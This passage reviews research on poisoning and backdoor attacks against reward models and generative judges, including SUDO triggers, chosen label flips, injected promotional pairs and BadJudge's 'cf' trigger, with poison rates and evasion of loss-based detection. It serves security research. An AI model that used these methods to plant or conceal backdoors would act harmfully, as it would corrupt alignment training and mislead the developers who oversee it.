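*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests Rando and Tramèr's released 7B reward model, trained with 10% poison, on 2,312 harmlessness pairs. The model ranked 73.9% of them correctly without the trigger, and adding SUDO reversed 92.5% of those correct rankings. Only about 5.5% of all pairs were ranked correctly both with and without the trigger. Most of the 27% accuracy that Rando and Tramèr measured must therefore come from pairs that the model ranked wrongly without SUDO and correctly with it. The trigger seems to have reversed the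 rankings the model had learned, whether they were right or wrong.

Clean accuracy barely changed at any poison rate. The largest fall was 1.6 points, in the 13B model with 0.5% poison. Chance alone can move accuracy measured on 2,200 pairs by a point or two, so it could explain the differences between the clean and poisoned models. The unpoisoned pairs evidently kept the false labels from weakening the model's general ability to judge quality, so an accuracy check would not have detected even 4,253 false labels.

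### What the reward margins add

Accuracy doesn't measure how large a reversal is, so Rando and Tramèr compared the reward margin of each test pair with and without SUDO. In the clean models, the two margins were positively correlated because the word made no difference. In the poisoned models, the correlation was negative and grew stronger with the poison rate. With SUDO, the harmful response won by the largest margin in the pairs that a poisoned model ranked most confidently without it.

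This pattern is expected if the model learned an interaction between the trigger and response quality, as it must when both responses share the prompt. Suppose the interaction changes the quality weight from 2 to −1. A pair with a margin of 4 then gets a margin of −2, while a pair with a margin of 0.2 gets −0.1. A general bias against the first response, or random noise, would not produce that relationship.

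The size of the margin also matters in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards themselves. A harmful answer that wins by 2 points increases the policy's reward more than one that wins by 0.1.

### Other triggers, chosen examples and model size

Rando and Tramèr repeated the reward-model attack with six other triggers: a dollar sign, a row of question marks, two strings of odd characters, and two run-together phrases, including "BeHarmfulNow". Accuracy followed a similar pattern with all six. The trigger's length and meaning made little difference, although most of the strings would rarely occur in ordinary prompts.

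They also tried two ways of choosing which conversations to poison. An "oracle" attacker picks the pairs with the largest gap between the scores a clean reward model gives the harmless and harmful responses. A "narrow" attacker poisons only prompts on a single topic, such as murder. The table shows the accuracy of the 7B model with SUDO in the prompt, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

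| Poison rate | Random | Oracle | Narrow topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |

The oracle attacker did worse than random choice at 0.5% and was clearly ahead only at 3%. This is surprising because flipped labels on clear-cut pairs produce the largest gradients under the Bradley–Terry loss, which should have reduced the number of examples needed. The larger gradients may matter only at the start of training, before the model begins to fit the false labels. A random sample also contains close pairs like many of those in the test set, which may help the reversal spread.

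The narrow attack is a better test of generalisation because its poisoned examples covered one topic, while the test set covered all of them. With 212 examples, the trigger failed to push accuracy below 50%, but from about 425 upwards the narrow attack was at least roughly as strong as the random one. The effect generalised further in the released model, whose poisoned labels concerned harmfulness rather than truth. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that SUDO reversed 96.9% of that model's correct rankings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

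A scalar reward model can therefore apply a trigger rule to inputs well beyond the examples that taught it. This complicates the idea that generative judges would spread a backdoor more widely if they generalise better, because with enough poisoned data the scalar model's backdoor already spreads almost as widely as it can.

Model size made no consistent difference. The 13B model was slightly harder to reverse than the 7B model at 0.5%, easier at 3%, and almost level with it from 4% on. Both models are small by current standards, and the 7B model is also weak outside its own dataset. It scores 41.8% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, while two recent models with 4 and 8 billion parameters score 83% and 87%.

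### From the reward model to the policy

Reversed rewards harm users only if the policy learns from them. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, using a 7B reward model in every case. They reused the reward model's training prompts, including those that ended in SUDO.

For the test, they generated an answer to each of 224 held-out prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model then scored the answers with SUDO removed from the prompts, so any difference in score had to come from the answers.

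The backdoor appeared in policies of both sizes at a poison rate of 5%, about 2,127 conversations, and was stronger at 10%. At 4%, the reward model already ranked about 70% of triggered pairs in the wrong order, but the 7B policy still answered the question about stealing clothes with "Please don't do that", even when the prompt contained SUDO. At 5%, the 13B policy suggested wearing the clothes and walking out of the store.

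Average scores on prompts without the trigger stayed level, which Rando and Tramèr take as evidence that the attack is hard to notice. The sample answers in their appendix make this less convincing, because without the trigger, the 7B policy with 10% poison answered all eight prompts with only an ellipsis. The unpoisoned policies were not much better, with many answers like "Sorry, what?", but a developer who read a page of output might still have noticed a change that the average score did not reflect.

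#### Why the second step needs more poison

One reason for the gap is that the attacker loses control after the reward model is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can write the harmful answer that the model will imitate. In PPO, the policy generates its own answers, and the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful one only if the policy happens to produce it. A higher poison rate helps the attacker by increasing the reward for harmful answers and putting more triggered prompts into PPO training. At 0.5%, one pass through the data includes only 212 triggered prompts.

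Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already copes with noisy labels from honest annotators, who often disagree. This explanation is weaker because the reward model trains directly on the labels, and 212 false ones were enough to reverse most of its rankings. A trigger also makes the false labels consistent, unlike the noise from ordinary disagreement.

The exceptions fit the first explanation better. When the policy trained for two passes instead of one, the backdoor appeared at a poison rate of 3%, though more weakly than after one pass at 5%. Two passes at 3% expose the policy to about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,127 in one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the rate matters more than the number of exposures. But the reward model with 3% poison was also less thoroughly reversed, with a triggered accuracy of 38.2% against 28.2%, which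 could also explain the weaker backdoor.

An attack limited to murder prompts, using the most harmful conversations on that topic, also succeeded at 3%. It worked well on murder but spread only partly to other topics. The reward model had generalized the rule to those topics, so the limit probably came from the policy's training, where all the triggered prompts were about murder. Rewards for harmful answers on other topics have no effect if no prompt on those topics contains the trigger.

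Reinforcement learning was still necessary for the general backdoor. Policies that only imitated the poisoned data, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, did not learn to comply with harmful requests on unseen prompts and topics. However, the result depends on developers reusing the same prompts in both stages. If they used fresh prompts for PPO, SUDO might never appear during the policy's training.

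### What later experiments changed

The researchers used far more poison in a follow-up study. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest to find the triggers in five poisoned 7B chat models. They set the poisoning rate at 25% to make sure every backdoor was strong. A clean reward model gave the five models average scores between 1.8 and 3.2 without their triggers and between −5.2 and −12.0 with them. Random strings also lowered the scores of four models by roughly 1 to 3 points. Backdoors this strong may therefore respond to more than their exact trigger, which would make them somewhat harder to conceal.

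Other researchers have reported success with much less poisoned data. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the SUDO attack under PPO on two newer models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and poisoned only prompts with violent intent. Both models gave harmful answers to about 62% of triggered violent prompts at a 1% poisoning rate, and to about 70% at a 10% rate. They gave harmful answers to 23% to 25% of normal inputs.

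Those numbers overstate the trigger's effect. The same SUDO-poisoned models gave harmful answers to 42% to 49% of violent prompts that came with an angry remark, which was not their trigger. SUDO therefore raised the rate of harmful answers by only about 20 points over a different addition to a violent prompt. The result still supports Rando and Tramèr's finding that an attack on one topic needs a lower poisoning rate.

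Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same Anthropic data and flipped labels in the same way. With randomly chosen examples, DPO needed 4% to 5% poison, as PPO had. But when they chose the pairs that a cleanly trained policy separated most strongly, 0.5% was enough for a clear effect. After five passes over the training data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a LLaMA-2 7B policy's answers at 3.42 out of 5 with about 212 selected examples, and at 3.43 with about 1,701 random ones. A clean reward model found a somewhat larger difference, in favour of the random set.

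This kind of selection resembles the oracle attack, which had made little difference to the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it against such efficient attacks. However, removing the reward model doesn't close the gap between how a model ranks responses and what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, models trained by DPO with 10% poisoned data learned to favour the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

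*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* poses the most serious challenge to the 5% figure. Its experiments poison the fine-tuning data and the reward-model data separately, using the same Anthropic conversations but newer models and an ordinary sentence as the trigger. When only the reward-model data was poisoned, at 5%, the policy almost never complied with harmful requests. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data also failed, because clean reinforcement learning suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning both datasets worked in the larger models. With 5% poison in the reward-model data, poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data, about 22 records, was enough to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's triggered answers clearly more harmful.

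The difference may come from what the policy can already do when PPO begins. Those 4,500 examples train it to refuse, so it rarely writes a harmful answer for the poisoned reward model to reward. A few poisoned fine-tuning records could make it write such answers more often. In Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, the fine-tuning data included the poisoned conversations. Their 5% threshold therefore applies to an attacker who can poison both the fine-tuning data and the reward model, and an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model may need more.

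The newer experiments also showed an effect of model size, which had not appeared in the comparison of 7B and 13B models. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested, resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the reward-model data was poisoned.

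## Chosen label flips and injected pairs against scalar reward models

The SUDO attacker edits prompts as well as labels. Two other attacks only flip labels, and one needs about a hundred times as many flips as the other, although they target nearly identical scalar reward models. Both models start from Meta's LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset, and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons between answers to risky questions. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed about 90 false labels to make the reward model favour one particular response. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) wanted a policy that writes longer answers. They failed with about 3,300 false labels and succeeded with about 9,900.

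### Promoting a single response

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker wants one target response to outscore the others. To make this as hard as possible, Wu and colleagues targeted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. The success rate is the share of other responses that the target beats. On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons, they reached 100% by flipping 0.3% of the labels, and accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely fell. The reverse attack, which pushes the best response to the bottom, worked equally well with the same share of labels flipped. Each result comes from a single training run.

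The attack needs so few labels because the dataset reuses a limited set of prompts and responses. Many pairs contain a near-copy of the target response, and the attacker flips pairs in which the near-copy was rejected. Although ninety labels are a tiny part of the dataset, they may be much of the evidence about the target. A rare trigger word gives an attacker a similar advantage.

The attack has no trigger, however. The reward model overrates the target every time, so the 0.3% figure doesn't show how much data an attacker would have to poison to plant a backdoor. The attacker also chooses from the whole dataset, which a dishonest annotator couldn't do. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the larger collection. On average, each handled about 1.4% of the data, more than four times what the attack needs, but the near-copies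 of a given target would probably be scattered among many annotators. In tests on robot control and Atari games, attacks became somewhat less effective as attackers saw less of the data, but the decline was fairly slow.

Those tests are part of a larger set of experiments that apply the same loss to small neural networks instead of language models. The table shows the best promotion attack in several of these experiments.

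| Task | Training comparisons | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chat answers, LLaMA-7B | 30,000 | 0.3%, about 90 | 100% |
| Product recommendation from Amazon reviews | 4,500 | 5%, 225 | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 1,250 | 10%, 125 | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other simulated robots | 1,250 | 10%, 125 | just over 50% |

Neither the share nor the number of flipped labels predicts success here. With 125 flips, the attack beat about 90% of the alternatives in one robot task but little more than half in two others, although all three datasets are the same size. The direction of the attack also matters. In Hopper, about a dozen flips pushed the best sequence of movements almost to the bottom of the ranking, while 125 flips did not quite bring the worst one to the top.

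Wu and colleagues also tested whether high training loss can identify the flipped pairs. They removed the examples with the highest loss, 1.5 times as many as the attacker had flipped, and retrained the language model. The attack still succeeded almost every time. One likely reason is that the flipped pairs resemble one another, so the first model had already learned to fit them.

### Changing a general preference

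Longer answers cost users more when a service charges by the token. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to lengthen a policy's answers without making it less safe, using the full PKU-SafeRLHF set of about 330,000 comparisons. In their main experiment they flipped 5% of the labels, about 16,500, all in pairs where the longer response had lost. They chose these pairs either at random or with RankPoison, which prioritizes pairs with a large difference in length and a small difference in safety.

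| Measure | No poison | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Policy's answers longer than the clean policy's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers from the policy | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

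The 16,500 false labels moved the reward model's preference for length by less than nine points, which left it roughly indifferent to length. Even so, reinforcement learning with this model made answers 36% longer on average. The shift was small because length varies in nearly every pair in the dataset, so the other 95% of the labels counteract the false ones. Far fewer labels counteract an attack on one response.

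The reward model's safety accuracy poorly predicted the policy's safety. Random label flips left that accuracy unchanged but nearly doubled the policy's share of harmful answers. RankPoison did less damage to the policy even though its reward model was slightly less accurate.

The same number of flips can have a much larger effect on another habit. When Wang, Wu and colleagues used 5% of the labels to favour exclamation marks, their measure of the marks' frequency in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Exclamation marks were rare to begin with, so the unpoisoned labels probably offered little evidence against them.

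#### A common word as the trigger

The researchers then tried to restrict the longer answers to questions that begin with "How". They again flipped 5% of the labels, but only in pairs with such questions. The poisoned policy gave longer answers than the clean policy to 70.15% of the "How" questions and 54.37% of the others. The reward model itself showed a much larger difference between the two groups.

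| Measure | "How" questions: clean | "How" questions: poisoned | Other questions: clean | Other questions: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 32.89% | 64.82% | 43.55% | 44.32% |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher | 70.97% | 60.15% | 69.72% | 70.09% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 65.27 | 80.82 | 62.26 | 71.09 |
| Harmful answers | 1.87% | 2.61% | 8.49% | 14.26% |

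The reward model's preference for length rose by 32 points with the trigger and by less than one without it. The policy was less selective, with answers growing by about 16 tokens on "How" questions and about 9 on the rest, so more than half of the effect appeared on prompts the attacker wasn't targeting. Learning to write more on some prompts probably also lengthens a policy's answers to others. The 54.37% figure therefore reflects leakage during the policy's training more than a poorly learned trigger in the reward model.

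This trigger requires many poisoned pairs because "How" is a common word. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contain it, so poisoning 5% of the whole dataset affects at least a fifth of the "How" pairs, and the rest keep their original labels. In the SUDO experiment, 212 conversations were enough to reverse most rankings, but every pair with the trigger had a false label.

The damage to clean performance is easy to miss. Safety accuracy fell by almost 11 points on "How" questions, but judging by the averages, these make up less than a fifth of the test set, so the fall across all questions would be less than two points.

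### Injecting new pairs

An attacker who writes the responses can teach the reward model about content that the original dataset hardly mentions. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker adds new pairs to a public dataset so that the trained policy will praise or criticise a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned responses by adding a favourable or unfavourable mention of the target to answers that people had preferred.

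The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. Its reward is the raw score that the ordinary output layer gives to the token "1", with no added output head. This architecture is partly that of a generative judge, but the model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and returns one number per response, so its results belong with those for scalar models.

The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to SHP, a set of 348,718 comparisons from Reddit, for a poison rate of 1%. They added 2,000 to a 43,835-comparison subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for a rate of 4.6%. Accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% to 73% on both datasets. They measured the attack by how often an answer with the wanted mention outscored the answer that people had originally preferred. Averaged over six targets and both tones, this share rose from 22.2% to 87.8% on HH-RLHF and from 64.7% to 89.8%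 on SHP.

The final figures are nearly equal, but the poison accounts for about 66 points on HH-RLHF, where 4.6% of the data was poisoned, and 25 on SHP, where 1% was. The clean SHP model already favoured PaLM 2's rewrites over most Reddit answers, perhaps because the rewrites were more polished.

The number of pairs the attacker needs also depends on how specific the goal is. Some injected pairs teach the reward model to prefer any mention of the target. Others are contrast pairs, in which a response that mentions the target in the wrong tone is the rejected response. Baumgärtner and colleagues varied the mix of these two types on HH-RLHF.

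| Pairs injected into HH-RLHF | Wanted mention beats the originally preferred answer | Originally preferred answer beats a mention in the wrong tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| 1,000, without contrast pairs | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| 1,000, half of them contrast pairs | 86.2% | 20.6% |
| 2,000, half of them contrast pairs | 87.8% | 78.7% |

With 1,000 simple pairs, the reward model rewarded almost every mention of the target, including mentions in the tone the attacker wanted to avoid. Using 2,000 pairs, half of them contrast pairs, restored the model's resistance to unwanted mentions to about its level before the attack, but did not strengthen its preference for wanted ones. An attacker who only wants publicity can therefore use half as many pairs, or possibly fewer.

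The reward model also generalized beyond the target's exact name. When the researchers replaced each target with a similar one, such as Coca Cola with Pepsi, the altered responses still scored higher than the preferred answers in 63.8% of HH-RLHF pairs and 75.4% of SHP pairs. They did not report how a clean model scores these responses, so it is hard to say how much of this effect comes from the poison.

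### What reaches the policy

Baumgärtner and colleagues used their reward models to train an 11-billion-parameter policy with best-of-N. The policy generates 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best one, and the policy is then trained to imitate the selected answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. An attack counted as successful if the share of top-ranked answers containing the attacker's intended mention was rising and had reached at least 10%.

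Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. Positive mentions appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers for all six targets on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on SHP. No negative attack came close to that level, and in five of the 24 combinations the share stayed at about 3% or less. The strongest attacks are also conspicuous because they need no trigger in the prompt, so the policy brings up Coca Cola even when the question is unrelated.

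The results suggest two conditions for success. In all but one of the successful cases, the reward model preferred the mention the attacker wanted at least 82.8% of the time. The attack always worked when more than 5.3% of the policy's answers contained that mention before best-of-N began. The attacker made this second condition easier to meet by also poisoning the fine-tuning data, as in the SUDO experiment, with 1,000 responses for HH-RLHF and 2,000 for SHP.

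Promoting a single response was easier at this stage. Wu and colleagues trained a policy with their poisoned language reward model, using a randomly chosen response as the target. The clean policy picked that response less than 1% of the time. The attack's success rate was 93% with 1% of the labels flipped (about 300) and 99% with 5% flipped (about 1,500).

#### Triggers with many wordings

A fixed trigger fails if a user phrases the request differently. In *GREAT*, Dutta and colleagues therefore used any violent request with an angry remark attached as the trigger. They generated 4,700 angry remarks with GPT-4.1 and chose a varied, representative subset for the poisoned data. They then tested the policy with remarks absent from the training data.

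Most of these experiments use DPO, which has no separate reward model. Only the smaller set that uses PPO with a reward model is relevant to scalar reward models. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B, trained with PPO, gave a harmful answer to a violent request with an unfamiliar angry remark. The model poisoned with SUDO is a baseline.

| Poison rate | Trained on SUDO | Trained on varied angry remarks |
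|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.7% | 65.5% |
| 10% | 49.4% | 75.4% |

Training on the angry remarks thus added 22 to 26 points. The policy responded to unfamiliar remarks (63.2%) about as often as to those it had seen in training (74.5%). Harmful answers to normal inputs stayed at about 22%, slightly below the rate for SUDO. At 1% poison, the attack used 100 different remarks about four times each, so no single phrase recurred often enough to stand out. Varied remarks therefore didn't require a higher poison rate than a fixed word, at least for an attack limited to violent requests.

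When trained with DPO on data with 1% poison, the larger Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of requests with unfamiliar remarks. At 10% poison, the rate was 85.6%. The policy learned directly from the false labels, so these figures can't serve as thresholds for a reward model.

#### Learning a preference without acting on it

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, published in October 2026, includes a DPO experiment that had a much weaker outcome and used no separate reward model. The trigger is a prompt about artificial intelligence, and the attacker wants the policy to express an unsolicited negative view of AI. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, one in ten was poisoned, and each policy trained on the pairs once.

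| Measure | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the attacker's response in poisoned training pairs, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Clean performance did not suffer. The policies' helpfulness scores rose by 1.0 and 18.3 points. Each result comes from a single run.

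The researchers suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains only the relative probability of two responses. If a policy gives the attacker's response a chance of one in a million and the alternative one in two million, it has learned the preference but will almost never write either. The near-perfect scores also come from pairs the models had trained on, while the 30% and 7% come from new prompts, so memorisation could explain some of the gap.

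In the same paper, a model trained by imitation learned to react to the same topic from far less poison. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 10,000 labelled examples to classify the sentiment of short texts. With 100 of the examples poisoned, it labelled at least 99% of new texts about AI as negative, although none of those texts were negative. Producing a one-word label is much easier than working an opinion into a full answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the training method. But a generative judge that outputs a grade has a task more like the classifier's.

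### Why one threshold misleads

No single poison rate describes how vulnerable scalar reward models are. The 0.3% and 3% figures for LLaMA-7B are both sound, but the first is the rate needed to promote one response in the reward model, and the second is the rate needed to change a policy's general style. Poison rates would be more useful if they were calculated over the pairs that contain the feature the attacker cares about, rather than over the whole dataset. By that measure, the attacks that need a low overall rate control most of the relevant evidence, while those that need a higher one compete with thousands of honest labels.

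Scalar reward models would look robust if a generative judge's backdoor were compared with RankPoison, but fragile if it were compared with the promotion of a single response. The SUDO experiment, with its 212 conversations, is a fairer reference for a judge with a rare trigger word, because it measures the reward model's own rankings before any policy learns from them.

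## A single-token trigger in generative judges

*BadJudge* is the closest counterpart to the SUDO experiment among generative judges. Tong and colleagues trained judges to give the top grade to any answer beginning with "cf", a meaningless two-letter string. They report that the attack worked at a poison rate of 1%, or about 1,000 records. At 10%, it ranged from almost useless to almost always successful, depending on which records the attacker could alter. The test set is small and some published figures contradict each other, so it is much clearer that the attack works than how well it works.

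### A rigged contest

The attacker enters a chat model in a contest and wants the judge to overrate it. Tong and colleagues made this model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on conversations that all contained the trigger, until it put the trigger in every answer. The judge then graded the model's answers to the 80 prompts in MT-Bench.

The main judge is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, fine-tuned for one pass on the first 100,000 records of the Feedback-Collection dataset. Each record holds an instruction, a response, a model answer, a grading rubric, and a written critique that ends in a grade from 1 to 5. In one record, a school principal asks how to handle a public dispute between two teachers. The critique praises the response's tact but adds that "it lacks the depth of a score 5 response". To poison this record, the attacker puts "cf" at the start of the response and changes the grade to 5. The attacker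 leaves the rest of the critique unchanged, so the judge is trained to give the top grade after a critique that says the response falls short of it.

Two other triggers rewrite the whole response. The style trigger imitates the Bible, so the principal now urges the teachers "to put on the whole armour of God". The syntax trigger forces the text into an unusual sentence pattern, which garbles it so that one response recommends "a mixture of both traditional and traditional approaches". Tong and colleagues consider these triggers less conspicuous than "cf", but anyone who read the records would notice both.

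With minimal access, the attacker adds the trigger only to responses that already have a grade of 5. With partial access, the attacker gives a 5 to random records. With full access, the attacker gives a 5 only to records graded below 5.

The attack succeeds on an answer if the judge gives it a 5. An unpoisoned judge would rarely do so, since GPT-4o-mini's average grade for the 80 test answers was about 1.6 or 1.7. Clean accuracy, the rate of exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini, was 42.5% before poisoning (34 of 80 answers), while a judge that picked grades at random would score about 20%. The measure is also crude, because it treats a disagreement of one grade the same as a disagreement of four.

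### Ten per cent poison

| Trigger | Access | Top grades before, % | Top grades after, % | Average grade, before and after | Clean accuracy after, % (42.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Minimal | 0 | 1.25 | 1.31, 2.33 | 55.0 |
| Rare word | Partial | 0 | 25.0 | 1.35, 2.96 | 46.2 |
| Rare word | Full | 0 | 93.8 | 1.51, 4.90 | 45.0 |
| Style | Minimal | 0 | 0 | 1.55, 1.24 | 47.5 |
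| Style | Partial | 13.8 | 85.0 | 2.38, 4.62 | 23.8 |
| Style | Full | 5.0 | 62.5 | 1.77, 4.00 | 33.8 |
| Syntax | Minimal | 0 | 0 | 1.39, 1.34 | 51.2 |
| Syntax | Partial | 0 | 10.0 | 1.38, 1.70 | 43.8 |
| Syntax | Full | 5.0 | 87.5 | 1.77, 4.71 | 25.0 |

When the attacker had minimal access, only one in 80 answers with the rare word received a 5. Tong and colleagues still report a 20% inflation of scores in this setting, because the rare word raised the average grade by about one point on a five-point scale. The other two triggers slightly lowered the average. Weak results like these are expected from a clean-label attack, and this attacker also plants fewer triggers, about 2,000 if the random sample was a tenth of the dataset and only a fifth of that sample had top grades.

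Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack grows stronger with access. The rare word and the syntax trigger fit that pattern, but the style trigger worked better with partial than with full access. The rare word's jump from 25.0% to 93.8% is hard to explain. Feedback-Collection contains each grade equally often, so a random sample of 10,000 records includes about 2,000 with a 5. The partial-access attacker therefore changes about 8,000 grades and the full-access attacker 10,000, and either way, every response with "cf" ends up with a 5. Choosing only low-graded records should help the attacker, but probably not by this much, since 1,000 chosen records were enough for a high success rate in another test.

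A variant of the attack gives further reason to doubt that the level of access matters much. The judge learns to give the lowest grade, 1, to answers containing the trigger, and the attacker gets a competitor to adopt a model that produces the trigger. The unpoisoned judge already gave 61% to 81% of these answers a 1. With the rare word as the trigger, the share rose to 96.2% under both partial and full access. The high starting share leaves less room for a difference between the two, but about 8,000 false grades were evidently enough to teach the judge this rule.

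#### How much could be chance

Each answer is worth 1.25 percentage points, and the original clean accuracy of 42.5% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The rare word's small gains in clean accuracy therefore don't show that poisoning improved the judge. The falls to 23.8% with the style trigger and 25.0% with the syntax trigger are harder to attribute to chance. Tong and colleagues report an average change of −2.56 points, but the 18 changes in their main table, including those for the attack on a competitor, average about −5.5.

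Differences between training runs could matter more than the choice of prompts. Tong and colleagues write that the main results are averages over three random seeds, but every percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 80, which averages of three runs often would not. Their list of training settings also gives only one seed. For the style trigger, the unpoisoned judge's baseline share of top grades is 0%, 5.0% or 13.8%, depending on the row, although neither the judge nor the trigger should have changed.

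It is also unclear whether the answers in the "before" columns contained the trigger, since the text implies that they did but the table's caption describes an unpoisoned contestant. This matters because short strings can fool even unpoisoned judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges approve wrong answers in response to trivial text such as "Thought process:". *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used short, natural-looking strings to turn "No" into "Yes", with false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The string "cf" seems not to have this effect by itself, since even the judge trained with minimal access gave only one triggered answer a 5.

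### One per cent poison

Tong and colleagues also varied the poison rate, using the rare word and full access. Their detailed results are as follows.

| Poison rate | Poisoned records | Top grades before, % | Top grades after, % | Average grade, before and after | Clean accuracy after, % (45.0 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.5 | 76.3 | 2.03, 4.54 | 22.5 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 1.79, 4.25 | 23.75 |
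| 5% | 5,000 | 0 | 95.0 | 1.99, 4.93 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3.75 | 95.0 | 1.95, 4.43 | 45.0 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0 | 97.5 | 2.04, 4.95 | 27.5 |

The success rate at 1% is 81.2% in the paper's results discussion, 76.4% in its introduction and 76.3% in this table. A conference poster by Tong and colleagues rounds it to "up to 80%". These differences don't change the conclusion that about 1,000 well-chosen records made the judge give a 5 to at least three-quarters of the answers.

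Other discrepancies between the text and the table matter more. In the text, the average grade rises from 1.4 to 4.6, which supports the abstract's claim that poisoning tripled the attacker's score. In the table, it rises from 2.03 to 4.54, little more than double. Clean accuracy falls by around 5 points in the text, but in the table it halves, from 45.0% to 22.5%, barely better than random grading. The table's row for 10% poison is also arithmetically impossible. If 95% of the answers got a 5 and the rest got at least a 1, the average must be at least 4.8, but the row lists 4.43. The version that Tong and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, contains the same figures.

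If the table is right, the attack with the fewest poisoned records did the most damage to ordinary grading. More false grades should do at least as much harm as fewer, so this pattern looks like a result of unstable training or measurement. The experiment therefore supports a claim that the attack is efficient but leaves open whether it is hard to notice.

The training objective in the paper raises another question. For a dataset $D$ of $N$ records with a poisoned part $D_p$ of $k$ records, Tong and colleagues write it as

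$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in D} L_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in D_p} L_i$$

The second term averages over the poisoned records alone, so with $N = 100{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}000$, each poisoned record would have about 100 times the weight of an honest one. An annotator who only contributes data could not give records that extra weight. The paper's algorithm mixes the poisoned records with the others, so the formula may be imprecise notation. But if the researchers trained with the formula as written, the result at 1% would greatly understate how much poison an ordinary attacker needs.

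### Choosing between two answers

For the pairwise judge, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the same Mistral model on Preference-Collection, whose records compare two responses. The judge then chose between answers from the attacker's model and answers from Google's Gemma-9b-it. The success rate is the percentage of the 80 comparisons that the attacker's model wins. The table gives this rate before and after poisoning 10% of the data.

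| Access | Wins, rare word | Wins, style | Wins, syntax | Clean accuracy, rare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18.8, 31.2 | 26.2, 7.5 | 21.2, 7.5 | 78.75, 65.0 |
| Partial | 27.5, 25.0 | 23.8, 7.5 | 18.8, 6.25 | 78.75, 43.8 |
| Full | 22.5, 95.0 | 21.2, 10.0 | 21.2, 6.25 | 78.75, 53.8 |

Only the rare-word trigger with full access clearly worked. With minimal access it gained 12.5 points, but the three baselines for the same word already differ by almost 9. With the style and syntax triggers, the attacker's model won less often than before at every level of access. The style trigger had worked well on the pointwise judge with only partial access, so results for one form of judging don't carry over to the other.

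Clean accuracy fell in all nine conditions, by 14 to 35 points. In six of them, including the partial-access attack with the rare word, the poisoned judge agreed with the reference less than half the time, which is no better than chance. Tong and colleagues call the drop under full access slight and attribute it to the flipped labels, which changed the mix of verdicts in the training data. But the same poison rate barely changed the SUDO reward model's clean accuracy, and 90% of the verdicts in this judge's training data were unpoisoned.

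A learned bias towards the first or second position is another possible cause. The paper doesn't report which of the two responses received the trigger or whether the researchers varied the order. Testing the responses in both orders would show whether position was responsible.

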